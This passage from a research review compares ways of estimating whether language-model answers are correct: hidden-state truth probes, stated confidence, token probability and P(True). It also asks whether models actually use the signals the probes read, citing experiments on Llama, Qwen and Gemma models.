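The probes were trained on 1,500 to 4,500 claims about varied topics, labeled by an automatic checker that used web searches. They were then tested on biographies of 30 people, which were checked against Wikipedia. AUROC rose only slightly with model size, from 0.726 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 0.736 for 8 billion, 0.745 for 70 billion and 0.758 for 405 billion.

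The probes beat semantic entropy, P(True) and SelfCheckGPT. They roughly matched the best sampling methods, which generate up to ten further answers and check which claims recur. On the 405-billion-parameter model, the probe needed about a hundredth of the computation of one such method using ten samples, because it processes each claim only once. Training the probe also requires labelled claims, which would cost about $10 to $30 per model at the $6.60 per 1,000 claims that Han and colleagues report for web searches and marking.

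However, Han and colleagues did not compare probes with token probabilities, which take even less compute. In Srey and colleagues' test on long answers, token entropy beat hidden-state probes on new subjects for all three models. Han and colleagues' results therefore show that probes are a good replacement for repeated sampling, but not that hidden states are needed.

The variety of the training data also affected how well probes worked on new subjects. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of a probe trained on varied topics fell from 0.80 on similar claims to 0.75 on biographies. The AUROC of a probe trained on biographies fell further, from 0.86 on similar claims to 0.71 on varied topics.

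Han and colleagues also used probes on one model to check text written by another. Probes on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models scored 0.767 and 0.773 on claims written by the 405-billion-parameter model, at least as good as the 0.758 from the large model's own hidden states. On text from the closed model GPT-4o mini, probes on the four Llama models scored 0.625 to 0.708. This makes the method practical for models whose internals are private. But even when the same model writes and checks the text, GPT-4o mini first rewrites each claim and removes it from its context. The probe therefore measures how a model represents a finished claim, which may differ from how the writer represented it while generating the answer.

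## Do the proxies agree, and does the model use what a probe reads?

The proxies overlap, but they don't all measure the same thing. A model's stated confidence tracks its willingness to stand by an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. Models use the internal state behind stated confidence both to report that confidence and to decide whether to withhold an answer. There is much less evidence that they use the direction a truth probe reads to choose what to say.

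### Four proxies in one conversation

Tran had Qwen2.5-7B answer 200 trivia questions, then sent a second message. Tran measured four proxies before and after that message. One version of the message asked for the answer again. The others challenged the answer and suggested either a plausible wrong answer or the right one. Tran trained the probe on the first answers and never refitted it.

The table gives each proxy's average change after the message, then its AUROC before and after the user offered a wrong answer.

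| Proxy | Asked again | Offered a wrong answer | Offered the right answer | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Sequence probability | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | +0.007 | −0.258 | −0.003 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

On the first answers, sequence probability, the probe and P(True) performed about equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.85. After the user offered a wrong answer, P(True) still ranked the model's answers well, but sequence probability and the probe lost more than half of their advantage over chance. Stated confidence fell whatever the user wrote, even when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose to 84.5%. No other model family showed this steady fall.

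The probe's score rose by 0.64 on average when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one the user had supplied, as a truth probe's score should. But it also rose by 0.38 when the model kept its wrong answer after being asked again. Tran concludes that the probe tracks which answer the model settles on rather than whether that answer is true.

That conclusion holds for only some models. On held-out questions, the probe's score for kept errors still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, but the pattern didn't hold up on four other models. The evidence is also correlational, since Tran never altered the hidden states. Even though the proxies disagree, one could still measure the model's belief well while the others are contaminated.

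### Where stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which Gemma 3 27B forms its stated confidence. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The model can attend only to earlier text, so its hidden state at the line break can't contain information about the instructions that follow. If altering that state changes the rating, the model must have computed part of the rating before the instructions appeared.

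Several interventions did change it:

- Steering the hidden state at the line break towards high or low confidence moved the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break did nothing.
- Copying the line-break state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.
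- Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed the rating's first token about 10% of the time, no more than in a control condition. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed the token 21% of the time.

So the model seems to evaluate an answer as it finishes writing it, store the result at the line break, and retrieve it when asked. This is probably not the only route, because a 21% change leaves most ratings intact. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information reached the colon through the tokens in between. Similar experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and a reasoning model, Magistral Small, also suggested that the result is stored at the token after the answer.

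The stored result contains more information than the token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the difference to a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even with this extra information, stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than the answer's average log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

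### Standing by an answer

If stated confidence contains more information than token probability but predicts accuracy no better, the extra information may reflect whether the model is ready to commit to its answer, as Kumaran proposes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the study, eight models, including GPT-4o and four reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model received its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know".

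Kumaran compared how well each proxy predicted the two outcomes:

gap = AUROC for the decision to commit − AUROC for correctness

Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the average gap for stated confidence was 0.16. For token probability, it was close to zero.

Stated confidence can predict a model's decision to answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it is an honest but poor estimate of accuracy. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%. The rating then predicts the decision perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models that didn't reason, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

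Something unrelated to correctness therefore influences both the rating and the decision. Kumaran regards it as a distinct component of commitment, but it could also be error. If the model misjudges an answer and the same misjudgement affects both its rating and its decision, the remainder would predict the decision but not correctness. The analysis can't easily separate these explanations, but under either one, stated confidence predicts the model's behaviour better than it predicts correctness.

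The hidden state just after the answer also predicts whether the model will withhold the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on that state predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen any mention of withholding answers. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as stated confidence and token probability combined. When Kumaran steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that didn't overlap with token probability, this changed how often it withheld answers. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses the state, though Kumaran ran the test in only one model.

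### What a right angle does and doesn't mean

The directions of Kumaran's two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a similar result for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. One probe predicted how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

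The geometry is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Hidden states in this model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large have a cosine similarity between −0.033 and 0.033 about 95% of the time. A cosine similarity near zero therefore means only that the two sets of weights overlap no more than unrelated ones would.

Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still give correlated scores. Suppose hidden states contain two numbers with a correlation of 0.8. A probe with weights (1, 0) is perpendicular to one with weights (0, 1), but their scores also have a correlation of 0.8. To find out whether two proxies agree, a researcher has to correlate their scores on the same answers, preferably within one level of difficulty.

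The angle also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar trained their two probes on hidden states from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence level. They then used differences between average hidden states to find both directions within a single prompt. When the model rated its confidence without answering, the directions partly agreed, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it answered and rated its confidence together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. This much change makes it hard to believe that the model stores its confidence along one fixed direction.

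*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of a mismatch. It reports that a single direction governs how uncertain a model's wording sounds, and that this verbal uncertainty correlates only moderately with the model's semantic uncertainty.

### Two cases where a probe did better

A probe usually beats stated confidence, as we would expect if the hidden states contain information that stated confidence omits. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast world events from news articles. A probe that pooled the hidden states of the model's reasoning had a much lower ECE than stated confidence. The same was true for two other open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

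They also removed influential articles from the prompt. In 23% of the cases where this mattered most, the forecast changed but the written reasoning didn't. Changes in the probe's activations correlated with changes in the model's behaviour at 0.57, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. The probe was thus a better guide than the written reasoning to what had influenced the forecast, but this doesn't show that it can detect whether the forecast is right.

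*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared probes with stated confidence on five open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the best post-answer probe's advantage over stated confidence.

| Task | Reduction in ECE | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Logic | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Probes that read the hidden state after the answer were generally better calibrated than those that read it before. Kale therefore trained a third kind of probe to predict the after-answer probe's score from the hidden state before the answer. This probe recovered much of the improvement in calibration without requiring the model to generate an answer, and it also worked on other datasets of the same type.

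The gains in AUROC are more informative than the reductions in ECE, because the probes were trained on marked answers. Xi and colleagues also used marked answers to fit a curve that converts each stated confidence level into the accuracy observed at that level. This lowered Qwen3-14B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's 0.015. But rescaling can't improve the order of the scores, so AUROC stayed at 0.825.

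### Training a model to state its probe's score

Few users can read hidden states, so several researchers have trained models to state what a probe reads. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using a probe's scores as the target confidence. Before training, the models' average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. After training, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The gain carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap with the probe, and only when Cacioli read the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the text.

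Xi and colleagues used a similar method for reasoning models. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, scored each with a probe just before the final answer, and replaced the model's stated confidence with that score. For example, Qwen3-14B named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed 85 to 66 without changing the answer or reasoning. They discarded examples whose wording clashed with the new number, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the rest.

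Models were also trained on other targets to test whether the probe mattered. The new question sets in the table are three collections of short factual questions.

| Confidence the model learned to state | ECE, trivia | ECE, new question sets | AUROC, new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Its original stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Share of samples that gave the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
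| Share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The share of sampled answers that are correct estimates the model's success on the training questions more accurately than the probe score does, yet it was a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's score on new questions because its hidden states already contain the information that determines the score. Part of the model's success rate isn't encoded there, so the model can only memorize that part question by question.

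The gain held on new questions of the same kind, but there is little evidence that it extends to new kinds of task. On competition mathematics, Xi and colleagues' original probe still ranked answers usefully, but its scores no longer worked as probabilities. They also cite a finding by Jang and colleagues that training of this sort doesn't transfer between families of tasks. Training also passes the probe's errors on to the model. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's average score was 0.67, and the model's stated confidence stayed high after training.

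A reward can also improve stated confidence without a probe. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model that states confidence p with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, then

expected reward = q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q. With q = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27. The paper argues that this training mainly changes how the model turns an existing internal signal into words.

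That may be right, but success after training is poor evidence about the model before training. Fine-tuning can create a connection between a hidden state and the stated number that the original model never used. Training also doesn't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a failed pre-registered attempt to teach a small Gemma model to state how often its answers agreed with one another. The training worked only after a later, unplanned change.

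### Does the answer depend on what the probe reads?

A probe can find information in a hidden state even when that information doesn't affect the model's output. Kumaran and colleagues could read both correctness and stated confidence from the hidden state at the token after the line break, but altering that state didn't change the model's rating.

Aniket Ghosh's blog post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (2026) reports the clearest test on factual statements. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models called 41% to 89% of that era's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without it, and their truth probes' scores for those statements also moved towards "true".

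Removing the truth direction reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the model used that direction to answer, removing it should have undone most of the effect. Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. This probe's scores had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe's scores can therefore correlate strongly with a model's answers even when the direction it reads has little influence on them.

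Despite these results, the models may still use information about truth. Ghosh used only linear probes and is less sure of the mechanism than of the shift. A model may hold the same information in several directions, so it could still use the others after one is removed. Cho and colleagues could still predict correctness moderately well after removing 32 directions one at a time, and their steering changed most models' error rates by several percentage points.

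Other interventions suggest that a correctness direction can influence a model without controlling whether it is right. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token after another. Steering one of these models along its correctness probe's direction changed how strongly it endorsed its answer but didn't control whether the answer was right. Steering towards "correct" even lowered the endorsement. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes the error signal in mathematical reasoning as diagnostic, not causal.

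### What would make a score the model's own assessment

A model's answer doesn't have to follow its assessment, just as a person playing a medieval scholar can say that the sun circles the earth without believing it. So the small effect in Ghosh's experiment isn't decisive on its own. The bigger problem is that the probe's score changed with the role. If the probe measured the model's private judgement, the score should have stayed the same unless the persona changed that judgement too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses a good control for this, comparing false statements the character would have believed with false statements on the same topics the character would have rejected.

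A researcher should count a readable signal as the model's own assessment only after showing that it tracks whether a particular answer is right. The signal has to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and do so better than a signal read from another model's hidden states. It should also fall when someone talks the model into an error and stay low when the model repeats one.

The researcher then has to show that the model uses the signal. Changing only the signal should change something that a self-assessment ought to affect, such as the model's stated confidence or its decision to withhold or revise an answer. The effect should have the expected sign and be larger than the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. It should also occur in the original model, before anyone trains it to report the probe's score.

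The state behind stated confidence passes much of the second test, since altering it changes both the model's confidence rating and its decision to withhold an answer. But it does poorly on the first test, because it tracks the model's commitment to an answer better than whether the answer is correct. The best truth probes track correctness fairly well, even among answers to the same question, but interventions so far have had only modest or inconsistent effects on what the model does. None of these experiments has shown that one signal passes both tests.
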